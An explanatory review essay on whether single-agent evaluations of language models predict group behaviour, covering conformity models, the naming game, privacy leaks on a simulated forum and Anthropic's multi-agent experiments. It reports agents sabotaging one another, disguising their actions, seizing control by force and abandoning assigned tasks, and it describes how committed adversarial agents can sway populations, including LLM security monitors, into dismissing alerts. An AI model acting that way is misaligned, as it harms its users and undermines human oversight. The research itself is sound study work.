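In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) came fairly close to a clean comparison. They asked six language models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, how far they agreed with 90 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Some statements were about instrumental harm (harming some people for a greater good), and the others were about impartial beneficence (equal concern for everyone's welfare, even when that requires personal sacrifice).

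Each model answered every statement 12 times alone. Groups of six agents then discussed the same statements in a shared chat, taking turns for four rounds, and the researchers averaged the answers from the last round. Some groups were six copies of one model, and others had one agent from each model. The prompt described even the lone models as members of a group, so a difference in instructions cannot explain the results.

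For most models, the solo answers did not reliably predict the group's. Groups often moved towards the ends of the scale, as if the agents were encouraging one another. A group that only averaged its members' opinions, as many of Yang's did, could not have moved this way. The mixed groups' scores also differed from the average of the six solo scores. In another arrangement, a supervising agent talked to each member separately and tried to get them all to agree on one answer, but the members' reasoning didn't consistently become more like the supervisor's.

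Erisken and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasons agents gave for their answers. Peer pressure was a common reason, especially in the mixed groups.

The conditions still differed in two ways. Agents in a group answered four times and could reconsider, while lone agents answered once. Letting lone agents answer four times would have shown how much of the shift came from reconsidering. The researchers also chose their prompt so that most groups would converge within four rounds. Lone agents got the same prompt, but a push towards agreement can only have its full effect in a group. The experiment is therefore better evidence that groups shift than that they converge without being prompted to.

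The solo scores were themselves unstable. Erisken and colleagues reversed both the statements and the answer scale, so that a given number still stood for the same moral view. For most models, still tested alone, the scores on instrumental harm changed a great deal, sometimes crossing the neutral midpoint. Solo scores may therefore fail to predict group behavior partly because they don't measure a stable preference.

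### Secrets on a forum

The gap looks much larger in a study of privacy. In *Got a Secret?* (listed in the conference programme as *Does Safety Molt?*), Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) built a simulated forum modelled on Moltbook. They gave each of 2,533 agents a detailed private profile of an invented human owner, with details such as health, money and work, and let the agents post and reply in 124 communities for 25 simulated days. They report that the rate of privacy violations by OpenAI models rose from 19.95 per cent in isolated tests to 45.30 per cent in social ones.

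These two figures come from different tests. The lower one is from CIMemories, an existing benchmark of single-turn tasks. The higher one is from a test in which an agent browsed and wrote on the forum for up to 50 actions, which gave it many more chances to make a mistake. Priyanshu and colleagues had frozen the forum, so the agent could read what others had posted, but no other agent was active to reply. The result is therefore at least as good a reason to test single agents with records of what others did as it is to test whole populations.

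Before freezing the forum, Priyanshu and colleagues had run it with all the agents active. Only about 1.8 per cent of replies disclosed something private, but the rate was 12.8 per cent when the previous reply in the thread had done so and 1.6 per cent when it had not. They conclude that disclosure is contagious.

Part of this eightfold difference could come from the topic. In the community for introductions, more than 16 per cent of posts and replies disclosed something, compared with under 2 per cent in communities about memory and software tools. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of replies are in threads where 16 per cent of replies leak, that the rest are in threads where 1 per cent do, and that no agent influences any other. The leak rate would still be 7.9 per cent after a leaking reply and 1.6 per cent after a clean one. Contagion may well be real, but showing it would require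 comparing replies within the same community or, preferably, comparing the same thread with and without the leak.

Priyanshu and colleagues made five versions of the frozen forum, from one without any planted posts to one in which every community had a post that casually revealed an owner's details. Comparing the versions would isolate the effect of other agents' example, but the researchers don't report leaks by version. They do report results with and without an explicit instruction to keep private information private. The instruction cut GPT-5's leaking posts and replies from 2,296 to 482, but GPT-4o's only from 2,624 to 2,102. A language model counted the leaks, and Priyanshu and colleagues advise treating the totals as an upper bound.

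### Facts that stay with one agent

Anthropic's August 2026 study covers a wider range of situations, all with Claude models. The group decisions mentioned earlier were about matters such as hiring and investment. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, but facts known only to individual agents should have shown them which option was right. The agents discussed the decision and then voted. If a majority means at least three of the four votes, coin tosses would have picked the right option 31 per cent of the time, so the models other than Mythos 5, at 17 to 36 per cent, did little better than chance or worse.

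The lone agent had all the facts, so it did better than the groups partly because their facts were scattered and partly because they failed to bring them together. Groups of Mythos 5 agents usually succeeded with facts scattered in the same way, so most of the other models' shortfall came from how they handled the discussion. Groups of people often fail similarly, by going over what everyone already knows. A fairer solo test would give one agent a decisive fact and a transcript in which three colleagues agree on the wrong answer, then check whether it speaks up.

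Anthropic ran a similar test for the opposite weakness, believing too much. One agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted informants. One informant lied at a fixed rate. The agent wasn't warned, but the reports overlapped enough for a careful listener to notice. When the lies were more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose the right route near 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. The test showed how models deal with unreliable informants, even though only one of the five participants was a real agent.

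A developer who used this result to make a model more sceptical could make groups of its agents worse at the hiring decision, where agents need to believe a lone dissenter. Anthropic makes the same point, which is a good reason to test in more than one social situation.

### What happens when copies work together

Some of Anthropic's group results do not depend on agents influencing one another. The agents that gave their branches of code the same name, for instance, had all just started work. In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", without any guidance on the subject. A tester could find such habits by running one agent 30 times and comparing the answers, but solo tests usually report a score averaged over runs, which does not show how alike the runs are. Testers would still need a population to find out whether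 the likeness does any harm.

The conditions clearly differed in the flooded job queue. Bandwidth was limited in advance, but it became scarce only because so many agents were competing for it. The agents produced this difference themselves, so it isn't a flaw in the experiment. The result does depend on a rule that left the agents no other way to coordinate. Anthropic suggests that a forum where agents could agree on procedures might help, depending on their instructions and how readily the model cooperates.

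In another experiment, agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma could communicate, but they still all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

The pricing game has no solo score, so the useful comparison is between groups with and without a private channel. Both had the same incentives, since every agent bought at the same wholesale price and was told to maximise its own profit. But the matching prices in the groups without a channel don't prove collusion, because sellers in full competition would also end up charging the same price, close to the wholesale cost. The matching is worrying only if prices stayed well above that cost.

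In one comparison, agents working together found far more than agents working separately, but the two sets of agents had different instructions. Anthropic had 45 Mythos Preview agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, with a forum for sharing ideas and reviewing one another's findings. They found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens, the word fragments in which models write. Agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million, so the group found about three times as many per token. But the separate agents were told to search only the core code of each project, and about half of the group's finds were elsewhere. Within the core code, the two methods used about as many tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so the group still added something.

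Building one product together was harder. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours making a fantasy game. With 80 agents, the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but got few of them accepted, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mainly by working in separate files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes accepted. Telling the agents which teams to form or putting one in charge made little difference, and all the games were bad.

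A solo programming test would not separate these models in the same way, because an agent working alone never has to fit its work around another agent's. The newer models' high acceptance rate could also mislead someone testing the group, because two of those models achieved it by hardly collaborating.

### Agents with incompatible goals

Anthropic also created the kind of conflict that Hammond and colleagues describe. Three copies of one model had to rewrite the same program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, protected their own, and sometimes disguised what they were doing.

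Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model and sorted the endings into four kinds: one agent shut the others out by force, all but one gave up, all agreed to a truce, or nothing was settled. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement, and dozens were still unresolved when time ran out. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually reached an outcome within two hours.

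The high rate of truces makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent won by force and only later restored the others' access and negotiated. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action sooner. Truces also did not always serve the users. Some Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program, and the losers then abandoned their assigned tasks.

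This experiment did not test an agent alone, and a lone agent would have had no rival to attack. The agents' instructions were also incompatible from the start, so the results do not show that the presence of other agents is enough to make an agent hostile. A control group of three agents with compatible tasks on the same machine would have helped to separate the effect of other agents being present from the effect of conflicting instructions. The experiment does show that models handle the same conflict very differently. A test in which one agent rewrites the program undisturbed would not show which model is likely to sabotage another agent's work.

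A scripted rival might have revealed the first hostile act, but probably not the whole conflict. Each agent's countermeasures gave the others new reasons to retaliate, and a script would have to anticipate every countermeasure. Population tests have their clearest advantage in long exchanges like this one, where the agents keep creating situations the tester did not think of.

### Too many populations to test

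The practical objection is that nobody can test every population. Ten models can form 5,005 different groups of six, ignoring order and allowing the same model to appear more than once. Testing each group a hundred times would take about half a million runs. Varying the instructions, the tools or who can talk to whom would require many more. Ten agents have 45 possible links between pairs, and so about 35 trillion possible networks.

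Anthropic's groups were mostly copies of one model, which avoids much of this variety but also leaves out much of what agents will encounter in use. Reid and colleagues recommend testing the system rather than its components, but accept that this can become impractical. The number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents, and the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, so testers have to repeat every run. Agents and the links between them may also change after release. Existing methods therefore rely on simplified simulations that differ greatly from the real system.

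They propose that a tester start with a few agents in a closed environment, where the agents can do little damage, and add more agents, permissions and realistic conditions as confidence grows. Along the way, the tester would introduce faults, such as a missing agent, a delayed reply or a corrupted result, and check whether the system contains them or makes them worse.

Testing a sample of populations is reasonable, since single-agent evaluations cannot cover every possible prompt either and developers still find them useful. But sampling works best when similar cases give similar results, and Granovetter's two crowds behaved very differently though they differed by only one person. If agent populations are that sensitive, a passed test with one population is weak evidence about the next, and the best theoretical argument for population tests also limits what they can prove. If randomness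 smooths out small differences, as it did in Macy and Evtushenko's larger crowds, a modest sample could be enough. Testers can find out which is the case by changing one member or one instruction at a time and running the group again.

Even a good sampling plan requires access to the agents. A company that runs every agent in its own system can test them together. But agents from rival developers will also meet. Hammond and colleagues warn that commercial secrecy could keep those developers from testing their agents jointly, and suggest that government AI safety institutes could arrange such tests. On the open internet, where Reid and colleagues expect agents to deal with unknown counterparts, a tester cannot list the members of the population in advance.

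## The case that group behaviour can be computed from one agent's responses

A tester who cannot run every population may still be able to calculate how each one would behave. Granovetter's full list of thresholds predicted how both his crowds would behave, but such a list is hard to get from people. Language models are easier to question, because a tester can put a fresh copy of the same agent into any situation as often as needed.

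In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured how one agent in the naming game responds to every record of past encounters it could have. They used these responses to calculate how groups of any size would behave. The team includes the researchers who ran the earlier naming-game experiments.

### Every memory an agent can have

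Flint and colleagues kept the rules of the earlier naming game, with two words to choose from and a memory of five encounters. Since each encounter can go four ways, there are 16 possible memories after two encounters and 64 after three, and the total is

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365.

The 1 stands for the empty memory of an agent that has not met anyone yet.

For each memory, the researchers wrote a prompt describing it and recorded how likely the model was to answer with each word. They did not have to collect many answers and count them. A language model gives a score to everything it could write next, and the prompt fixed the point at which the chosen word would appear. The researchers read the scores of the two words at that point, w₁ and w₂, and converted them into a probability:

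q = e^(w₁/T) / (e^(w₁/T) + e^(w₂/T)).

Here q is the probability of choosing the first word, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. The 1,365 values of q are the agent's complete policy for this game. A simulated agent looks up the value of q for its current memory, picks a word using that probability, and adds the encounter to its memory, dropping the oldest encounter if it already has five.

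The method takes little compute. One round among 1,000 live agents has 1,000 encounters and requires 2,000 answers from the model, more than the whole table contains. The same table also works for a population of any size.

In a preprint with the same title, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) checked the stored probabilities against answers that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, wrote out in full. They asked it 1,000 times about each of the 64 memories that contain three encounters. The two methods differed significantly for four of the 64, and chance alone would produce about three. In three cases they also ran groups of live agents, and the outcomes were close to the simulated ones. Each of those comparisons used 50 live runs or fewer, so they could have missed a gap of several percentage points.

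### An agent's first choice and its group's final one

Flint and colleagues extracted policies from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B for eleven pairs of words with a social meaning, such as "man" and "woman". They then compared an agent's first choice, made with an empty memory, with the word that groups of 24 agents settled on in 1,000 simulated runs.

Group outcomes differed from agents' first choices in three ways. With "American" and "Mexican", agents leaned towards "Mexican" at first, and groups settled on it even more often. With "White" and "African", agents had no preference at first, but groups favoured "African". With "straight" and "gay", agents leaned towards "straight" at first, but groups settled on "gay". Llama and GPT-4o showed all three patterns. For "her" and "his", agents of all four models made nearly the same first choices, yet groups of Qwen and Phi agents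 favoured "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents favoured "his".

A constant preference in individual agents could explain only the first pattern. In the standard mathematical version of the naming game, agents with a constant preference for one word produce groups with a stronger preference for the same word. A group can create or reverse a preference only if its agents' choices depend on what they remember, in a way that favours one of the words.

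The empty-memory test is the closest thing here to a single-agent evaluation, and it fails to predict the group's behaviour. The prediction succeeds when it also uses the other 1,364 answers, which come from the same agent, still questioned alone. In the formula from the beginning, the table gives the policy π(B | h), and the simulation computes Dₙ(h), how often each history comes up.

Quadir, a communications officer at City St George's, University of London, writes in the university's announcement that "no amount of single-agent evaluation will reveal" such outcomes. This is true of an evaluation that leaves out other agents' choices, however often a tester repeats it. But the claim is too strong in general, because every number in the researchers' table came from a single agent.

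### Larger groups are more predictable

The table below shows how often simulated groups of GPT-4o agents settled on "African" rather than "White".

| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

All four figures follow from the same 1,365 probabilities. In a group of three, a couple of lucky matches can fill everyone's memory with one word, and the group settles on it before a slight asymmetry in the agents' responses has had much effect. In a group of 1,000, luck in one pair cancels out luck in another, while the asymmetry pushes every pair the same way.

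Outcomes became more predictable as groups grew for every model and word pair, but at very different rates. Llama groups choosing between "short" and "tall" always picked the same word, even with only two agents. For Qwen groups choosing between "Black" and "White", the outcome remained uncertain up to about 10,000 agents. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more, so a test with four agents would have predicted the wrong word for larger groups. Andrea Baronchelli, the study's senior author, therefore recommends testing a range of group sizes. This would be expensive with live agents, but with a stored policy the researchers could simulate groups of two to a million agents.

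Knowing an agent's policy perfectly does not remove the uncertainty in small groups. The best possible forecast for three GPT-4o agents is "African", and it will be wrong 40 per cent of the time. An operator with many such groups could still plan for how often each outcome occurs overall.

### The mean-field equation

For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replaced the simulation with an equation. It uses a mean-field approximation, which substitutes the population average for an agent's particular partners.

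Let xₖ be the share of agents whose memory is k. Let Pₖ(i, j) be the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after it meets an agent with memory j. These probabilities follow directly from the table. For example, the agent picks the first word and its partner the second with probability q(i) × (1 − q(j)), and the agent's new memory is then the old one with that encounter added. The shares change according to

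dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j).

The first term removes agents that had memory k and have just had another encounter. The double sum adds agents that arrive at memory k, weighting each kind of meeting by how often it occurs. The earlier Llama forecast did not track these changes in memory, and the lean in the second encounter favoured the letter that lost.

The equation explains why large groups are predictable. All agents start with an empty memory and nothing in the equation is random, so it gives only one path for the group. Chance can push a small group off this path, but its effect shrinks as the group grows.

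The equation also shows what happens to a group that has already agreed. Full agreement on a word is an equilibrium if agents who remember nothing else always repeat it. It is stable if a small disturbance dies out, which the researchers tested by calculating the growth rate of the most persistent disturbance. A negative rate means agreement returns. In the preprint, the rates for Llama were +0.43 for agreement on "White" and −0.45 for agreement on "African", so a large group that started out agreeing on "White" would abandon it after a slight disturbance. For GPT-4o both rates were negative, so a group that already agreed on "White" would keep it. Testing only newly formed groups would not reveal this, because large groups of new GPT-4o agents always end on "African".

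For "less" and "more", agreement on either word was unstable in groups of Llama agents. The equation therefore predicts that large groups will never agree, and in the simulations they didn't.

Flint and colleagues found the same general patterns with other temperatures, payoffs and memory lengths. They also tried a version in which agents gave each other short reasons for their choices. Groups of neutral agents still developed a preference, which was stronger in larger groups, but the researchers say they need more tests to find out whether reversals also occur in this version.

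### Conformity and bias

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) reduces an agent's response to two numbers. In the paper's simulations, each agent supports one of two opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At every step, one randomly chosen agent sees a list of what all the others support and picks an opinion. The agent has no memory, and the list does not include its own previous opinion.

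If Nₐ agents support the first opinion and N_b the second, the group's opinion is

m = (Nₐ − N_b) / N,

which runs from −1 (everyone supports the second) to +1 (everyone supports the first). De Marzo and colleagues measured how often an agent picked the first opinion for different values of m. For almost every model and pair of opinions, the results were close to

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh β(m + h)].

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1. β measures conformity, because a larger β makes the agent's choice depend more sharply on the majority. h measures bias. An agent is undecided when m = −h, so if h = 0.1, a 55 to 45 majority for the second opinion cancels the agent's preference for the first.

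An agent that has just chosen contributes +1 with probability P(m) and −1 otherwise, which averages 2P(m) − 1 = tanh β(m + h). The group's opinion stops drifting when this average equals the present opinion:

m = tanh β(m + h).

This is Granovetter's condition F(r) = r with a smooth curve instead of a list of thresholds. Physicists use the same equation to model a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with an outside magnetic field.

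If h is positive, the agents prefer the first opinion, and a majority for the second can persist only if the equation has a stable solution with a negative m. The solutions are the points where the curve tanh β(m + h) crosses the straight line m. If β is 1 or less, the curve is never steeper than the line and crosses it only once, at a positive m. If β is above 1, the curve can cross the line three times. The two outer crossings are then stable, and the middle one is a tipping point from which the group moves towards one of them.

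A stronger bias shifts the curve and brings the two lower crossings together until they merge and disappear. At the moment they merge, the curve just touches the line and has the same slope, 1. The slope of the curve is β(1 − tanh² β(m + h)), and at a crossing the tanh equals m, so

β(1 − m²) = 1, which gives m = −s with s = √(1 − 1/β).

Putting m = −s into the equilibrium equation gives −artanh(s) = β(h − s), where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The largest bias at which a wrong majority can stay trapped is therefore

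h_c = s − artanh(s)/β.

### Two models that agree when the group is split

An agent's preference alone is not enough to predict the group, as an invented example shows. Model A has weak conformity and a fairly strong bias (β = 0.8, h = 0.25), while model B has strong conformity and a weak bias (β = 2, h = 0.1). Both have βh = 0.2, so when the rest of the group is evenly split, each picks its preferred opinion with probability ½(1 + tanh 0.2), or 59.9 per cent.

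| Others who support the preferred opinion | Model A picks it | Model B picks it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29.3% | 5.7% |
| 30% | 44.0% | 23.1% |
| 50% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| 70% | 73.9% | 88.1% |
| 90% | 84.3% | 97.3% |

When 10 per cent of a group supports the preferred opinion, an agent of model A picks it 29.3 per cent of the time, so support grows. An agent of model B picks it 5.7 per cent of the time, so support shrinks.

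Solving m = tanh β(m + h) gives the final result. Model A has one equilibrium, near m = +0.58, so every large group of A ends up with about 79 per cent of agents supporting the preferred opinion. Model B has two stable equilibria because its bias of 0.1 is well below the limit h_c, which is 0.707 − 0.881/2 = 0.27 for β = 2. Almost everyone is on the preferred side at the first, near +0.97, and more than 96 per cent are on the other side at the second, near −0.93. The tipping point between them is near −0.20, so a group of B stays on the wrong side if more than about 60 per cent of its members start there.

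Someone who tested the two models only with an evenly split group would consider them equally safe. Groups of B that started evenly split would look safer, since they usually end up closer to unanimous support for the preferred opinion. Asking a single agent one more question, with nine out of ten others opposing the preferred opinion, would reveal the difference.

### Nine models and a hundred pairs of opinions

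De Marzo and colleagues estimated β and h for nine models: two versions of Google's Gemma 3, four Qwen models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The 100 pairs of opinions covered subjects such as taxes, policing and abortion, along with a few harmless ones such as cats and dogs.

Gemma 3 27B groups could be trapped on more than 60 per cent of the pairs, Gemini groups on about 60 per cent and GPT-5 mini groups on about 30 per cent. One such pair for Gemma was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups of 50 that started evenly split moved to the first opinion. When 35 of the 50 agents started with the second, some runs ended on each side, and when 45 did, almost all runs stayed with the second. Llama 3.1 8B groups were not trapped on this pair. Gemma groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels ended on renewable energy from every starting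 point.

To test the limit h_c, the researchers picked 20 pairs at random for each model and started ten groups per pair with about 95 per cent of the agents on the disfavoured side. The calculation mostly predicted correctly whether a group would stay there or recover. This is good evidence for the method, since β and h came from the choices of individual agents and the test used whole groups.

However, a model's β and h depend on how the opinions are presented and on the size of the group. De Marzo and colleagues introduced the list of opinions in five different ways, for instance as a survey or a group discussion. The curve stayed S-shaped, but β and h changed enough to move some pairs into or out of the trapped region. As groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, β tended to stay the same or rise and the bias tended to shrink, so larger groups may be easier to trap.

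An earlier paper, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo and Castellano, 2024), reported the opposite trend, with the pull of the majority weakening as groups grow until agents can no longer coordinate. In the formula, agents without a bias can no longer agree once β falls to 1. The two studies used different models, which may explain the disagreement. Until someone resolves it, a tester should measure β with a list as long as the one the agents will see.

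De Marzo and colleagues call a trapped group misaligned, meaning that it holds the opposite of the opinion it would reach from an even split. By this definition, a group that prefers cats is misaligned when it settles on dogs. If the models' shared preference were harmful, a group trapped on the other side would count as misaligned even though its position was better. Flint and colleagues use the term in a similar sense and state that it does not mean a departure from human values.

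The experiment may also exaggerate conformity. The agents saw labels without arguments, they did not know what they had supported before, and the researchers had switched off or minimised the models' step-by-step reasoning. This left the agents with little except the majority view on which to base a choice. Groups might not stay trapped if their members could argue, especially about a question with a correct answer.

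### How many stubborn agents it takes

Stubborn agents, which always support one opinion, can also push a group into the wrong equilibrium. De Marzo and colleagues added such agents to a group and later removed them. The ordinary agents respond to everyone on the list, stubborn or not, so the same equations predict how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn a majority.

For the invented model B, the threshold is about 0.28 stubborn agents per ordinary agent, so adding 15 stubborn agents to a group of 50 would be enough to cross it. While they are present, the equilibrium near +0.97 disappears and the group slides to the wrong side. After they leave, the group stays near −0.93. A group of model A agents would also shift, but it would return to +0.58 once the stubborn agents left because it has no other equilibrium.

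The predicted thresholds tracked the observed ones across the real models, with some scatter. De Marzo and colleagues conclude in their abstract that "small numbers of adversarial agents" can shift a population irreversibly. "Small" is a fair description of some cases, where they report that fewer than 10 per cent is enough. It doesn't fit their main example, in which they added 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary ones, making 41 per cent of the group stubborn. They probably needed fewer, because in another experiment with the same pair they never used more than 30, and the group apparently still switched sides.

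In the contrasting example, 225 stubborn agents joined a group of 50 Gemma agents and argued against renewable energy. The Gemma agents came to agree while the stubborn agents were present, but returned to their earlier view after the stubborn agents left. An attacker could therefore change such a group's view only temporarily.

The equation depends on the majority an agent sees, so an attacker may need fewer agents if they post constantly enough to look numerous. For the same reason, someone could change a single agent's answer by showing it a made-up list of peers, without any real population.

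### When agents see only their neighbours

Both calculations assume full mixing, meaning any agent can meet or observe any other. Real agents are more likely to deal with the same few partners. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) therefore places the stored naming-game policies on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents.

The network seldom changed which word won. Of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, 42 reached agreement in every run on every network, and in 40 of those 42 the same word won most runs on every network. The other two both involved GPT-4o. In one of these, with full mixing, "she" beat "he" in 95 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents and in all runs with more. When each agent had only four fixed neighbours, "he" won 71 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents and all runs with 100,000. The mean-field equation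 would have predicted the wrong word for this network, and it would have been wrong in more of the runs with the larger population.

The other two combinations were the Llama pairs that do not reach agreement in large mixed groups. Groups choosing between "young" and "old" always agreed when each agent had four fixed neighbours, but failed to agree when Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the neighbours before every encounter. Agreement therefore required lasting relationships between agents, which a mean-field approximation leaves out.

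These results count against the equation more than against the idea of computing group behaviour. Passaro and colleagues used the same tables to simulate who met whom, without querying the models again. This method works as long as an agent's choice depends only on its memory.

The network also affects how many stubborn agents an attacker needs. On the most uneven network, the median needed was 3 per cent of the population when the stubborn agents held the best-connected positions, 16 per cent when they were placed at random, and 35 per cent when they had the fewest connections. An estimate based on full mixing cannot show this difference, because every position in a fully mixed group is the same.

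Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, found a different problem, which is that an agent can respond differently to the same share of supporters when it has more contacts. Their agents, all running on one small Mistral model, decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of their contacts had shared it. An agent almost never shared a post that 2 of its 10 contacts had shared. When 20 of its 100 contacts had shared the post, it did so between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. A curve like P(m), which depends only on the share of others who support something, would give the same probability in both cases. A simulation cannot correct this unless the tester has also measured how the agent's response changes with the number of contacts.

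When Baumann and Starnini measured an agent's response separately for each number of contacts, they could predict how far posts spread among 1,000 live agents, although two of the four posts spread slightly sooner than predicted. Predictions based on an average over all numbers of contacts were much worse, especially on networks where a few agents had many contacts. The full measurement took about two million queries per post.

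### More options and mixed groups

The number of possible memories grows quickly when agents have more options, as it did in the naming game with ten names. When agents write freely, there are too many possible memories to list, so a tester has to decide which features of a conversation matter. De Marzo and colleagues keep only the size of the majority, which is enough when that is all the agents see.

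Flint and colleagues and De Marzo and colleagues also used identical agents in each group. In the naming game, an agent does not know which model its partner runs on, so a mixed group could be simulated with one table per model and a record of which agents use which table. If agents can recognise one another, or if some models argue more persuasively than others, a tester needs a response for each combination. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) found strong influence for some pairs of models and strong backfiring for others, which suggests that these combinations matter. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, predicted opinions in a group that mixed two models, but they fitted their equation to records of group discussions rather than to one agent's answers.

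The design of the experiments also explains much of the method's success so far. Baumann and Starnini point out that they expected their predictions to match, because their agents saw only the post and two numbers, and the researchers had measured the response to every possible combination. The same is true of the naming game, where an agent has only 1,365 possible memories and researchers can test them all. But a coding agent that has read its colleagues' messages for a week is in a situation that no one has tested.

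## Where the response to others has to be measured

When an agent could have more histories than anyone can test, a tester has to choose which ones to use. The tester can invent histories and show them to a single agent, or run a population, record what its members saw and did, and estimate their responses from the records. Inventing histories takes fewer resources and lets the tester vary one thing at a time, but agents in a group may never encounter those histories. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, tried both methods on the same task.

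### Two nearly identical alerts

In their experiment, 12 copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, act as security monitors. In each run, the agents respond to one alert, such as an unusual data transfer, by escalating it for human review or dismissing it. They meet under the rules of the naming game, with the same reward for matching a partner and the same memory of five encounters, except that the memory also includes the partner's job title.

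The six alerts ranged from suspicious to plainly harmless. Populations settled near a single agent's judgement when the evidence was clear, but not on two alerts in the middle that differ in one detail. In the first, a minor log entry is missing, and in the second, it arrived late and matches the other records. An agent alone dismissed the first 38.8 per cent of the time and the second 34.5 per cent, a gap of 4.3 percentage points. Populations dismissed the first about 26 per cent of the time and the second about 54 per cent, a gap of 28 points in the opposite direction.

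The solo figures average over both orders of the two options, but the population prompts always listed escalation first. The populations also ran at a lower temperature, which pushes probabilities away from 0.5. With both settings matched, the solo probabilities would be about 0.36 and 0.25. Their ranking is still the opposite of the ranking in the populations, so these settings don't explain the reversal. However, neither alert has an officially correct answer, so the result concerns a borderline judgement, not a broken safety rule.

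### From records to a forecast

For the single-agent method, Magistrali and Shani invented histories that varied the number of dismissals, their positions and the agent's own past choices. They then used the responses to simulate a population. For the second alert, the simulation overestimated the average dismissal rate by 0.18.

For the other method, they recorded 12 populations without adversaries. They grouped the decisions by d, the number of dismissals among the five remembered partners, and averaged the probability of dismissal in each group. These averages form a curve, g(d), with six values, g(0) to g(5). They used the curve to forecast the effect of replacing k of the N = 12 members with committed agents that always dismiss.

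The forecast has four steps:

1. Suppose the honest agents dismiss with probability m. Since the committed agents always dismiss, a randomly chosen member dismisses with probability φ = [(N − k)m + k] / N.
2. Treat the five remembered partners as independent draws. The probability that exactly d of them dismissed is then C(5, d) φᵈ(1 − φ)⁵⁻ᵈ, where C(5, d) is the number of ways to choose d encounters out of five.
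3. Weight each value of the curve by the probability of the corresponding memory: F(m) = Σ C(5, d) φᵈ(1 − φ)⁵⁻ᵈ g(d). This is how often honest agents would dismiss if the others behaved as supposed in the first step.
4. Find the m for which F(m) = m, as in Granovetter's condition for a riot that has stopped growing.

Magistrali and Shani archived forecasts for the second alert before running the attacks.

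| Committed agents | Forecast rate of dismissal | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 12 | 0.599 | 0.606 |
| 4 of 12 | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| 5 of 12 | 0.680 | 0.685 |

The average error is 0.0058. The test was easy to pass, though, because the criterion allowed an error of 0.05 and the three measured rates are close together. Guessing 0.65 every time would also have passed, with an average error of 0.029. Magistrali and Shani had chosen the type of model after seeing attacks by one, three and six agents.

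Two errors also partly cancelled. Honest agents dismissed more often at a given d than the curve implied, but they had fewer dismissals in memory than the second step assumes. In ten further conditions, with up to 48 agents, every forecast was higher than the measured rate, but by no more than 0.05.

The equation has only one solution for each k, so it predicts that a population will recover once the committed agents leave. When honest agents replaced six committed ones after 5 or 30 rounds, dismissal of the second alert returned to about 0.53 in both cases, close to its level before the attack. The groups studied by De Marzo and colleagues, by contrast, could stay trapped.

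### A forecast that missed

The method did worse on the first alert, for which Magistrali and Shani published the whole curve. The table applies the equation to that curve, with a small correction so that no agent is paired with itself.

| Dismissals remembered | Chance of dismissing, g(d) | Share of memories, no committed agents | Share of memories, six committed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.8% | 24.5% | 0.1% |
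| 1 | 22.3% | 39.8% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 26.6% | 25.8% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 34.7% | 8.4% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 49.0% | 1.4% | 40.1% |
| 5 | 66.1% | 0.1% | 25.8% |

Weighting the second column by the third gives a dismissal rate of 24.5 per cent. Weighting it by the fourth gives about 48 per cent, which was also the archived forecast for the end of a 30-round attack. The measured rate was 60 per cent.

One weakness is that the recorded populations contained few histories like those in an attack. Two thirds of the memories under attack should contain four or five dismissals, but the curve is based on only 97 recorded decisions with four dismissals and 11 with five. Invented histories would have helped, because a tester can show an agent five dismissals as often as needed.

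The curve also doesn't account for what committed agents say. With three committed agents, the equation predicts a rise in dismissal of about 9 percentage points. The measured rise was 7 points when those agents gave no reasons and 21 points when they presented themselves as senior experts and gave a fixed argument. The agents that gave no reasons had the same senior title, so the argument probably accounts for most of the difference.

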